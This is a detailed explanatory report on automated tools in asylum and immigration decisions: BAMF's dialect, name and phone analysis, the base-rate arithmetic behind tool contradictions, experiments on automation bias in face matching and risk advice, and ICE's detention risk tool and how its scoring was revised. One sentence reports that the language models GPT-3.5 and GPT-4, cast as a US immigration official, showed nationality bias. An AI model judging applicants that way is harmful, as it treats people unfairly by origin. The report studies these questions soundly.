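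Many applicants also do not speak a single clear dialect. Beck mentions people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and people whose speech has changed after years in several countries. BAMF uses DIAS when an applicant's origin is unclear, so they may well be more common among the people it tests than in a collection of clean recordings. Recording by telephone adds another difficulty. BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) has sections on recordings of insufficient quality and on repeating them. These cover an obviously bad line but not a clear recording of mixed speech.

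BAMF could learn about these problems from real cases, but it told the researcher Derya Ozkul in 2022 that neither linguists nor native speakers recheck DIAS results. Keiner warns that if the software learned from its own unverified results, it would reinforce its mistakes. This is a real risk because BAMF uses its own recordings for the Arabic models, although it says trained linguists check the training data.

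#### What the results by nationality suggest

According to the German government's 2022 answer, DIAS reports failed to support 3.0 per cent of Moroccan applicants, 4.2 per cent of Algerians and 29.3 per cent of Syrians in the first half of that year. If DIAS wrongly contradicted 15 per cent of honest applicants from every country, the Moroccan figure would be about 15 per cent even if every Moroccan had told the truth. The error rate for honest Moroccans and Algerians must therefore be well below the headline 15 per cent, and the rate for others may be above it.

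The Syrian figure has at least two possible explanations, and there isn't enough data here to separate them. More people may have falsely claimed to be Syrian, because Syrians had a good chance of protection at the time. Or the software may misjudge some real Syrians, such as those who, like Karim, grew up near the Iraqi border.

The highest rates were for Yemenis, at 72.2 per cent, and Sudanese, at 70.6 per cent. DIAS has no separate model for either country's dialects. But these percentages could come from as few as 18 and 17 cases respectively, and the rate for Yemenis in 2021 was only 8.7 per cent. The figures are therefore weak evidence, though they do show that a proper test is needed.

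The 2024 evaluation by the technical university TH Nürnberg may be a test of the matching tools' accuracy, but in June 2026 Beck reported that its results still had no publication date. The government had once expected an evaluation by mid-2018.

### Name and phone reports

There is even less evidence on the other two reports. The German government has no count of how many name reports were wrong. When asked how often phone reports were wrong, it referred to its regular asylum statistics and said it could not be more specific.

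BAMF could test both tools fairly easily by running them on the names and phones of volunteers whose nationality it already knows and counting how often each report points to the wrong country. The phone test should include people who bought their phone second-hand or share it with relatives, because testing only phones that have had one user would make the software look more accurate than it is.

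### What a contradiction is worth

An officer who hears that a tool is right 85 per cent of the time may assume that when it contradicts an applicant, there is an 85 per cent chance that the applicant is lying. This is wrong because, as with the name tool, the chance also depends on how many applicants lie. As an illustration, take 1,000 applicants of whom 950 state their origin truthfully, and a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time for both groups. These are the expected numbers:

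| | Tool supports the claim | Tool contradicts the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| Untruthful | 7.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

The tool contradicts about 143 truthful applicants and 43 untruthful ones. An officer who believed every contradiction would therefore be right only about 23 per cent of the time.

The tool is still informative. Before the test, an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of being untruthful. A contradiction raises this to 23 per cent, and a supporting result lowers it to about 1 per cent. A 23 per cent chance is a good reason to ask more questions, as BAMF's instructions require, but is far too low to justify rejecting a claim. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were untruthful, about 59 per cent of the contradictions would involve untruthful applicants.

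In this example, the tool contradicts 18.5 per cent of applicants, and officers recorded almost the same share, 19 per cent, for DIAS in early 2023. This similarity does not confirm the assumptions, because a tool that wrongly contradicted 19 per cent of honest applicants would produce the same share if nobody had lied.

#### Why a recognition rate is something else

The example uses two error rates: how often the tool's result contradicts a truthful applicant and how often it supports an untruthful one. BAMF publishes neither. Its recognition rate is the share of test recordings whose dialect the software identifies correctly, which can differ from both error rates.

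When DIAS labelled Karim's speech Iraqi, it may have recognised the dialect correctly and still contradicted a true claim. Even with a recognition rate of 100 per cent, it would miss every false claim where the applicant's real country shares a dialect with the claimed one. For example, it can support a Levantine Arabic speaker's false claim to be Syrian.

In *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, Manzotti argues that speech can show where a person grew up and mixed with others, but that nationality is a legal status and may be that of a different country. This objection would apply even to a perfect dialect recogniser. She also concludes from the recognition rates that DIAS gives a wrong result for around 20 per cent of applicants, but this assumes that their speech resembles the test recordings, which nobody outside BAMF can check.

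The overall rate also depends on the mix of dialects in the recordings. A program that recognised 95 per cent of Maghrebi speakers and 75 per cent of Levantine speakers would score 85 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. In an office where four out of five applicants spoke Levantine Arabic and the rest Maghrebi, it would be right only 79 per cent of the time.

### When two tools agree

If the dialect report and the name report both point to Iraq, Karim's officer may feel much more confident than with either report alone. How much confidence is justified depends on whether the tools make their mistakes independently.

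A second tool with the same 85 per cent accuracy could check the same 1,000 applicants. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, both tools will contradict about 21 truthful applicants (950 × 0.15 × 0.15) and 36 untruthful ones (50 × 0.85 × 0.85). About 63 per cent of the applicants contradicted by both tools are therefore untruthful, compared with 23 per cent when only one tool is used.

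If the second tool repeats 60 per cent of the first tool's wrong contradictions and 90 per cent of its correct ones, both tools contradict about 86 truthful applicants and 38 untruthful ones. Only 31 per cent of the contradictions the tools share are then correct. If the second tool always repeated the first, the figure would stay at 23 per cent.

Karim's family background could easily produce this kind of agreement between the reports. If he grew up near the border and has Iraqi relatives, that would explain his dialect, his calls to Iraqi numbers and why his name is common in Iraq. The officer would then have three reports pointing to Iraq for the same reason, and a Syrian could well have that background.

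Tools can also share an input. BAMF's checks of the central register and the national visa file both use the applicant's name, so if a clerk misspells Karim's name, both checks may find nothing. The officer could take the two empty results as good evidence that Karim has no earlier record, even though the same typing error caused both.

Matching should be more accurate with both fingerprints and faces than with either alone, since a stranger with a similar face is unlikely to have similar fingerprints. But if staff save one applicant's fingerprints and photo in another applicant's file, later searches will match both to the wrong name. A laboratory test does not count this as a matching error, because the software has matched the fingerprints and face correctly.

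Even carefully prepared data contain wrong records. In NIST's test of group differences, about 0.2 per cent of the people in the database had photographs listed under different sexes, because of typing errors or a change in the sex they reported. The EU's linking rules require sex to match exactly, so such a difference between two systems would be enough to produce a yellow link for a traveller whose fingerprints match perfectly.

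## Experiments on people who decide with automated advice

Agencies count on officers to catch the mistakes that matching tools make. Experimenters can measure how well people do this because they know the right answer to every case and control the advice each participant sees. The experiments closest to migration work use photographs of faces. The first difficulty they reveal is that most people are bad at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger, a problem that has little to do with trust in software.

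### Choosing from a candidate list

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches the existing passport photographs and shows an officer the closest matches, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test based on this task. The participants were 24 passport officers who check such lists in their daily work, 7 specialist facial examiners, and 48 students and members of the public. Each person saw 180 lists of eight faces and had 18 seconds per list to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

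The officers were right on 48.1 per cent of the lists and the untrained group on 47.6 per cent. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but caught no fraud. The examiners reached 69.1 per cent, mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners were as likely as the other two groups to answer "not there".

The software makes the officer's task harder because it picks the most similar strangers from more than a million photographs. In an older experiment, researchers compiled lists of ten faces from photographs taken minutes apart, and people made errors about 30 per cent of the time. Ageing also makes the task harder. In a first round with 36 students, accuracy was 45.1 per cent for photographs of adults and 39.0 per cent for photographs of children aged 6 to 13, even though the children's photographs were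 closer together in time. This matters for asylum databases because Eurodac holds face images of children from the age of six and BAMF's photograph comparison also covers children.

Individual officers' scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, and years of service made no difference. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which passport officers compared a live person with the photograph on a card. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs, and again experience did not help. An agency would probably gain more by testing its staff's face-matching ability and assigning the work accordingly than by relying on seniority. It is less clear that training would produce more people like the examiners, because there were only seven of them and they may have been naturally good at the task, or have learned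 from feedback and from each other.

Real fraud is also much rarer than in the test. The 2015 article cites an estimate of one fraudulent passport application in 400 and reports that officers check about 60 lists a day, so an officer would meet a genuine match about once every seven working days. People find rare targets harder to spot. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the impostors when half of the pairs contained one, and nearly half when only 10 per cent did.

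Unlike these participants, an asylum officer who checks a match can take longer than 18 seconds, compare names and dates in the two files, and ask the applicant. But the officer's visual check alone is a weak safeguard against a false match, even before the software influences the officer's judgment.

### How a label shifts judgment

To measure that influence, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper (*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, 2020). A control group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. Half of them believed the labels came from a computer and half believed they came from a human. Each pair appeared with one label for some volunteers and the opposite label for others, so the researchers could measure how the label affected judgments of the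 same two faces.

| Label shown with the pair | Different people accepted as the same | Same person recognised | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label "same person" raised the rate of false matches from 17 to 25 per cent compared with the label "different people". The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people recognise and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly accept, then:

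- sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0. A higher *d′* means people distinguish the faces better, and a higher *c* means they require more similarity before they say "same". The criterion *c* works like the threshold *t* in a matching program. The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion but left their ability to compare faces roughly unchanged.

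Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found that on-screen labels similarly influenced people's decisions, even after they were told to ignore them, and suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, *d′* should have dropped, but it was only slightly lower with the label "same person", and the difference was within the margin of error. If the problem were inattention, an agency could tell officers to look harder, but people who look carefully and then apply a laxer standard need a different remedy.

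The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a human, although 18 per cent said they distrusted identifications by other people and only 8 per cent said they distrusted those by a computer. An agency therefore cannot remove the effect by having a colleague review the match first. At BAMF, a central contact point checks photograph matches and forwards only those it accepts. An officer who receives a match is in much the same position as a volunteer looking at a green page.

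These labels were right only about half the time, so the volunteers would have lost nothing by ignoring them. A good matching program is right far more often, so it makes sense for people to move their judgement towards its answer.

### When the system is usually right

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment with 129 Americans recruited online. Each person saw 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, the person judged whether the faces matched, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told everyone that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time; it was wrong on six pairs.

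The advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one 1,513 times, and from a correct answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. They would have scored 92.3 per cent by always following the system, but they rejected a good deal of its correct advice.

The reviewers in this experiment made the combined result worse than the system's own, which casts doubt on the idea that a human reviewer makes a matching system safer. However, they had no information to add, because they could not look at the faces again after the advice appeared and knew nothing else about the people. Human review is most likely to help where the officer has information that the software lacks. For example, an officer who reviews a Eurodac hit can find that the two records list different parents or that one man was in prison when the other crossed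 the border.

Time pressure increased people's reliance on the system. They changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and on 14.8 per cent of those seen for 10 seconds. Hurried people did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but this was a weak test because there were only two errors at each speed. The researchers' first experiment, which used an easier set of faces, had found no significant effects.

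Uncertainty had a larger effect. When the system was wrong, people who had only guessed switched to its answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for people who had felt certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels also had more influence when masks covered part of the faces. A blurred or ten-year-old photograph in an asylum file might well have a similar effect. If so, officers would rely on the software most when it is least reliable, because such photographs are also harder for the algorithm.

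One way to counter this is to show officers how sure the system is. Mueller and colleagues tested the idea on Londoners, using 160 pairs, of which only 10 per cent were impostors. The advice came from a real recognition system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved about equally, and nobody reached 100 per cent. But people who saw only the verdict drifted towards answering "match", which is most harmful at a border, where the point is to catch the rare impostor. The verdict also shifted their confidence about equally on clear and borderline pairs, while scores close to the threshold shifted people's confidence much less than clear ones did.

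The result supports showing scores, but the groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other, so differences between the people who signed up may explain part of the gap. The system also made no mistakes, so the experiments cannot show whether a score helps people catch them.

### Advice about other people

A face match has a right answer, but many public decisions require a judgment about a person, which leaves more room for prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments on such decisions in the Netherlands. In the first, citizens received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm did not follow it more than the others did,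 so the researchers found no automation bias.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and citizens. If they are right,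 the effect may weaken as memory of the scandal fades.

*'Just like I thought' (2023)* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system, a tool that uses crime data to recommend where or how to act. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This tendency is related to selective adherence but broader, since the intuition need not concern any ethnic or national group. It can help when an officer with sound judgment resists bad advice. But if an agency buys a fair system to correct its officers' prejudices, the system won't do so if they follow it only when it agrees with them.

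*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an American experiment by Green and Chen on predictions of reoffending. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. An applicant's nationality could have a similar effect in asylum cases, although none of these researchers tested this.

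The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by automated systems. About 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with automated recommendations. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, because they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Fair recommendations reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. For a migration agency, this suggests that correcting the software does more good than asking officers to compensate for it, though neither is enough alone.

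### Advice before or after one's own judgment

If advice distorts judgment, an agency could ask officers to record their own view before seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third. Half the participants saw the system's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards.

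On the third case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing the wrong advice gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the advice and had to confirm or change their answers. Their accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent, from 49 correct answers to 32. The other group scored 34.2 per cent at the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

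Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Many of the others must have chosen "medium", the only other wrong answer, so the system drew them away from the right answer even though they disagreed with it. An agency that counted agreement rates would record each of these cases as an override, and so as proof of independent judgment. A similar effect could go unnoticed with Britain's recommendation tool for GPS tags if an officer who thought the tag should come off rejected advice to keep an ankle tag but chose a carried device as a compromise.

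In the second experiment, 260 participants judged nine cases, giving their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the system suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen the advice put it at 28.2. When the evidence pointed to guilt and the system suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong advice thus moved people's judgments by about ten points. Judging first again did not protect the final decision. After seeing the advice, only 31.3 per cent of those who judged first and 29.5 per cent of the others got all three misleading cases right.

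Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which the same idea had better results. In one, by Buçinca and others, people choosing food with fewer carbohydrates were less likely to follow wrong advice if they answered first. In the other, by Green and Chen, people made the most accurate predictions about defendants when they judged both before and after seeing the advice. The evidence therefore supports recording an officer's first judgment, mainly because the agency can use it afterwards. If it differs from the final decision, a supervisor can see that the advice changed the officer's mind and ask why. Agudo and colleagues go further and propose that the human decide first, the software give a second opinion, and a third party examine any disagreement.

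### Warnings, responsibility and explanations

Warning officers that the software makes mistakes is easier than changing the order of their work. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested such a warning on 93 people, 90 per cent of them full-time students. Participants played personnel managers and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard rated every applicant, but in each task it overrated two unsuitable people and underrated a suitable one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

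A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the system's assessment, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages, and the control group opened 8.3. In the second, the warned group spent 32 seconds on records of applicants' chatbot conversations, and the control group spent 15. On most other measures, the difference was too small to be reliable. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, although participants said they felt more responsible.

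Neither message led to better choices. All the groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher than the control group did, at 4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale. Warnings may make officers feel surer of a decision without improving it, perhaps because they have clicked through more pages.

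People who checked more chose better applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful participants may have been better at both. Unlike the reminder, the warning also came with an explanation of how the system worked, so it is hard to say which part of the text had the effect. BAMF's instruction that a dialect result is only an indication resembles the warning, while a legal notice that the officer makes the final decision resembles the reminder. On this evidence, a warning is more useful than a reminder, but an agency shouldn't expect much from either.

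Older experiments reviewed by Kupfer and colleagues suggest why the reminder failed. In flight simulations, making people answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. Other research found that people decide better when they must explain how they reached a decision than when they answer only for its outcome. This suggests that asking officers which two records they compared, and what differed, would work better than asking for a signature.

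Having a second person review a decision may help less than agencies hope. In one of the flight simulations, crews were misled by automated errors as often as people working alone. Crew members talk to each other and can share a mistake. Hua and colleagues, however, cite research in which humans and algorithms judged faces independently, and a formula that combined their judgments was more accurate than either alone. A senior official who approves a decision after reading the recommendation and the officer's note is more like a crew member than an independent judge.

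Seeing a system fail seems to reduce people's reliance on it more than a written warning does. In experiments on industrial process control, people who had seen the system go wrong during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that organisations deliberately build errors into their systems and point them out when staff overlook them. A migration agency would have to do this with invented cases, since a planted error in a real file could harm an applicant.

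Explanations have helped less in experiments. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted them. Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single overall score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, and found no difference in the quality of people's choices. A separate reason to provide explanations is that they may help a lawyer challenge a decision.

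### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, so people who followed both too readily would show no bias. Howard and colleagues found this pattern and presented it as a bias. In their experiment, labels strongly influenced people, with no difference between human and computer labels. Kupfer and colleagues mostly counted clicks and seconds. Each measure is reasonable, but a finding of "no automation bias" on one is weak evidence about the others.

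The same problem affects comparisons between the laboratory and real offices. Agudo and colleagues contrast the few participants who accepted wrong advice in their experiment with officials in Catalonia, who disagree with a tool for predicting prisoners' reoffending in only 3.2 per cent of cases. But the Catalan figure covers all the tool's ratings, including the correct ones, while the laboratory figure covers only wrong advice. If wrong ratings are rare, officials could agree with about 97 per cent of all ratings and still reject a large share of the wrong ones.

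It also matters how easily people can see that the advice is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the system anyway. Agudo's participants had just read the statements that contradicted the system, so only the strong form could mislead them, and few accepted the advice outright. Kupfer's participants had to open further pages to find the errors. An officer who accepts the British recommendation for Samuel's return without opening his file shows the weak form, which a requirement to open the passport scan might prevent. Having to open more pages would not help an officer who shows the strong form, such as one who hears Karim's good explanation of his dialect and still believes the software.

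Professionals, too, can follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so despite contrary readings on the cockpit instruments, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They may abandon a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)*, the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency will dominate, and complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. Hua's participants showed both tendencies within half an hour, accepting some wrong verdicts and rejecting many correct ones. Averaging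 across all cases could make such people look well calibrated.

People come close to using advice sensibly under favourable conditions. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played an online game in which they drilled for oil with suggestions from a program. They relied on the program more when it was more accurate, and showed neither automation bias nor aversion. But the game revealed the yield after every click, so players quickly learned how good the advice was. Asylum officers rarely get such feedback. They may learn of a wrongful refusal years later through an appeal, and may never learn that they accepted a false identity.

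Asylum cases also often lack an agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* uses hiring to show that it is hard to establish that automated advice has unduly influenced a decision when people dispute what a fair outcome would be. Experimenters can count errors in face matching, but when officers judge whether a story about persecution is credible, experimenters could at most measure how much the advice changes the officers' judgments, not whether it improves them.

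### Students, online participants and officers

None of these experiments tested immigration or asylum officers. The Australian passport officers come closest, and Mueller and colleagues say that a study with police and Border Force staff is still needed. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration official and choose between pairs of invented applicants. The models showed biases about nationality, but no officer saw their choices, so the experiment does not show how such advice would affect officers.

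In face-comparison experiments, students are acceptable substitutes for ordinary officers but poor ones for specialists such as facial examiners. White and colleagues found that students and ordinary officers had almost identical scores. This finding has exceptions, since Mueller and colleagues mention German passport officers who did better than novices, although those with longer service did worse.

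Students and online participants are less convincing substitutes when the decision involves judging a person. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. But the Dutch civil servants did not show the selective adherence that the Dutch citizens had shown. The effect of experience is also inconsistent. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice about mammograms, but that experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems the system had not flagged.

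The working conditions differ even more than the people. Hua's participants finished in about 22 minutes on average and Kupfer's had at most ten minutes for each task, with nothing else to do. An officer may use the same tool for years, see it get hundreds of cases right, and have targets to meet. Kupfer and colleagues expect automation bias to be more common when people have a heavy workload and several tasks at once, so their experiment may understate it. But an officer knows that a mistake could send someone back to danger or let an impostor through, and may take more care than a student taking part for course credit. The experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

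White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check in their ordinary work, which would avoid most of these problems. A migration agency could do this with photographs of consenting volunteers, count how many its officers find at the start and end of a long day, and remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

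## How officers use recommendations in practice

Ordinary office records can show how often officers depart from a recommendation and in which direction, but not how often they catch a wrong answer, which planted test cases would show. Detailed records of this kind exist for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people. Since 2012, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whether to detain someone while their case continues.

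The scoring rules were secret for years. When researchers requested them in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. The researchers sued in federal court in Minnesota and settled on January 19, 2017. Evans and Koulish (2020) then published the rules in *Manipulating Risk*. The settlement also produced summary results for 1.4 million assessments.

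### How the detention tool scores people

DHS built the tool after a critical 2009 review of immigration detention. The department wanted to reserve detention for people who might be dangerous or abscond, and to make decisions more uniform across the country. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) describe the tool as a "nudge": the Obama administration expected officers to lean towards detention and hoped that a neutral recommendation would move them towards release.

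An assessment has six steps:

1. The officer records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or a history of torture.
2. The software checks whether the law requires ICE to detain the person.
3. It adds up points for risk to public safety, mostly from criminal records.
4. The officer asks about home, family and work, and the software combines the answers with immigration records into a score for flight risk.
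5. The software converts each score into low, medium or high, and combines the two levels into a recommendation.
6. The officer can record disagreement with reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

The supervisor must write an explanation to override the recommendation, but can accept it without one. The acceptance screen of Britain's IPIC tool works the same way. The supervisor can open the individual factors behind the risk levels but does not have to.

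The tool could recommend release, detention with a bond (a sum the person can pay to be released), or detention without bond. It could also refer the case to the supervisor without a recommendation. It calculated the suggested bond by adding the two scores and multiplying the total by $1,000. ICE used 19 versions of the rules between 2012 and 2016. The table compares the first national version with the rules from February 2015, for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

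| Flight risk | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2012: release. 2015: release | 2012: supervisor decides. 2015: supervisor decides | 2012: bond. 2015: no bond |
| Medium | 2012: supervisor decides. 2015: supervisor decides | 2012: supervisor decides. 2015: no bond | 2012: bond. 2015: no bond |
| High | 2012: bond. 2015: supervisor decides | 2012: bond. 2015: no bond | 2012: bond. 2015: no bond |

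Luis is a hypothetical man who crossed the border without permission in 2005 and comes to ICE's attention after his second traffic offence in three years. He lives with his daughter, a US citizen, has had the same address for two years, and has a lawyer. Under the first version of the tool, each offence adds 2 points, so his public safety score is 4, which counts as low. Living with family, having a stable address and having a lawyer each subtract 1 point from his flight risk score, and having a citizen child subtracts 2. His flight risk score is −5, just enough to count as low, so the tool recommends release. Without the lawyer, his flight risk would have been medium and the supervisor would have had to decide.

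In January 2014, ICE lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from 4 points to 3. Luis became a medium risk although his record hadn't changed, and his case went to the supervisor. In February 2015, ICE stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, so the tool would have recommended his release again. But if he had crossed the border after 1 January 2014, his date of entry alone would have added 14 points and made him a high flight risk, regardless of his family ties.

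### When supervisors disagreed

In February 2013, just after the national rollout, supervisors were overriding 25 per cent of recommendations. Evans and Koulish give these figures for recommendations and decisions at that time:

| Outcome | Recommended by the tool | Decided by supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
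| No recommendation | 20% | – |

Supervisors denied bond far more often than the tool did, but they also released more people. At least nine in ten of those they released had no release recommendation. The tool had referred some of these people to supervisors, so the figures do not show how many of the releases were overrides.

Supervisors most often overrode the tool because the person was in expedited removal, a procedure in which an immigration officer can order someone deported without a court hearing. The law generally requires detention in these cases, but the tool had been recommending bond. The supervisors were therefore correcting a flaw in the tool, which ICE fixed later that year.

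Drink-driving was the second most common reason for overrides. In about 30 per cent of cases with a drink-driving charge or conviction, supervisors rejected a recommendation of bond and detained the person without it. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving record. These overrides followed local policy rather than anything the supervisor had noticed about the individual.

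Koulish and Calvo compared how often officers disagreed with the tool's recommendations for people at different levels of public safety risk. Under a version that ICE used in 2012 and 2013, officers disagreed in 32.6 per cent of low-risk cases and 17.8 per cent of high-risk cases. Under a version from 2015 and 2016, they still disagreed in 20.3 per cent of low-risk cases, but in only 1.7 per cent of high-risk cases.

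The researchers attribute part of this gap to "punitive bias", which they measure as whatever caseloads, flight risk and the other factors in their model do not explain. That remainder could also reflect good reasons for officers' decisions. DHS acknowledged that the tool left out relevant facts, including threats to national security and conditions in the person's home country.

The effect of elections is harder to explain in this way. As the 2016 presidential election approached, the overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent, although the scoring rules had not changed. On 26 September, the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump. Officers disagreed with 26 per cent of low public safety ratings over the 44 days around that date, but with 43.5 per cent on the day after the endorsement and 53.1 per cent on the day after that. There were only about 115 such cases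 on an average day, so two days are weak evidence that the endorsement itself had an effect. The longer rise before the election is more convincing.

### Changing the advice to suit the officers

ICE responded to the overrides by changing the tool's scoring. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that the new scores would bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making, and that it expected fewer overrides. For most drugs, ICE raised the points for a recent possession conviction from 2 to 4, which was now enough for a medium public safety risk. It also made some scores more lenient, for example by reducing the points for petty theft and giving more weight to family ties.

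Officers overrode nearly 22 per cent of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6 per cent after the 2014 changes, according to a DHS review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. It is unclear whether the first figure includes cases in which the tool made no recommendation. HSToday, a trade news site, reports that it made none in 18.4 per cent of 228,095 decisions up to December 2013. If the 22 per cent includes those cases, supervisors overrode about 27 per cent of the recommendations they received.

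*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that ICE judged the tool by how often officers overrode it. This test was circular, because an agency that changes its advice until officers accept it will get a higher agreement rate whether or not the decisions improve. Koulish and Evans asked for the evidence behind the scores and received none. Nothing in the documents showed that people with low scores committed crimes after release.

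The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) similarly called the tool time-consuming and not effective in determining whom to release or under what conditions. The report came out a year after the changes that had cut the override rate by about two thirds.

ICE was right to treat overrides as information, since they had exposed the mistake about expedited removal. But the drink-driving overrides looked the same in the statistics as those caused by that mistake. ICE needed to know what happened to people after release to tell whether overrides reflected a flaw in the tool or a habit of the office. It already had some of this data. In the 2012 contract year, 851 of the 17,524 people who left its supervised release programme had absconded (4.9 per cent), and other police agencies had arrested 705 (4.0 per cent).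 These figures cover only the time people spent in the programme, but ICE could have compared them with the same people's risk scores.

In February 2015, ICE removed bond from the recommendations. It also replaced most of the flight risk factors with dates that matched the Obama administration's deportation priorities. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors granted bond in 16.4 per cent of cases under the first version and 2.7 per cent under the 2015 version. People who were still legally eligible for bond often had to wait weeks to ask an immigration judge for it.

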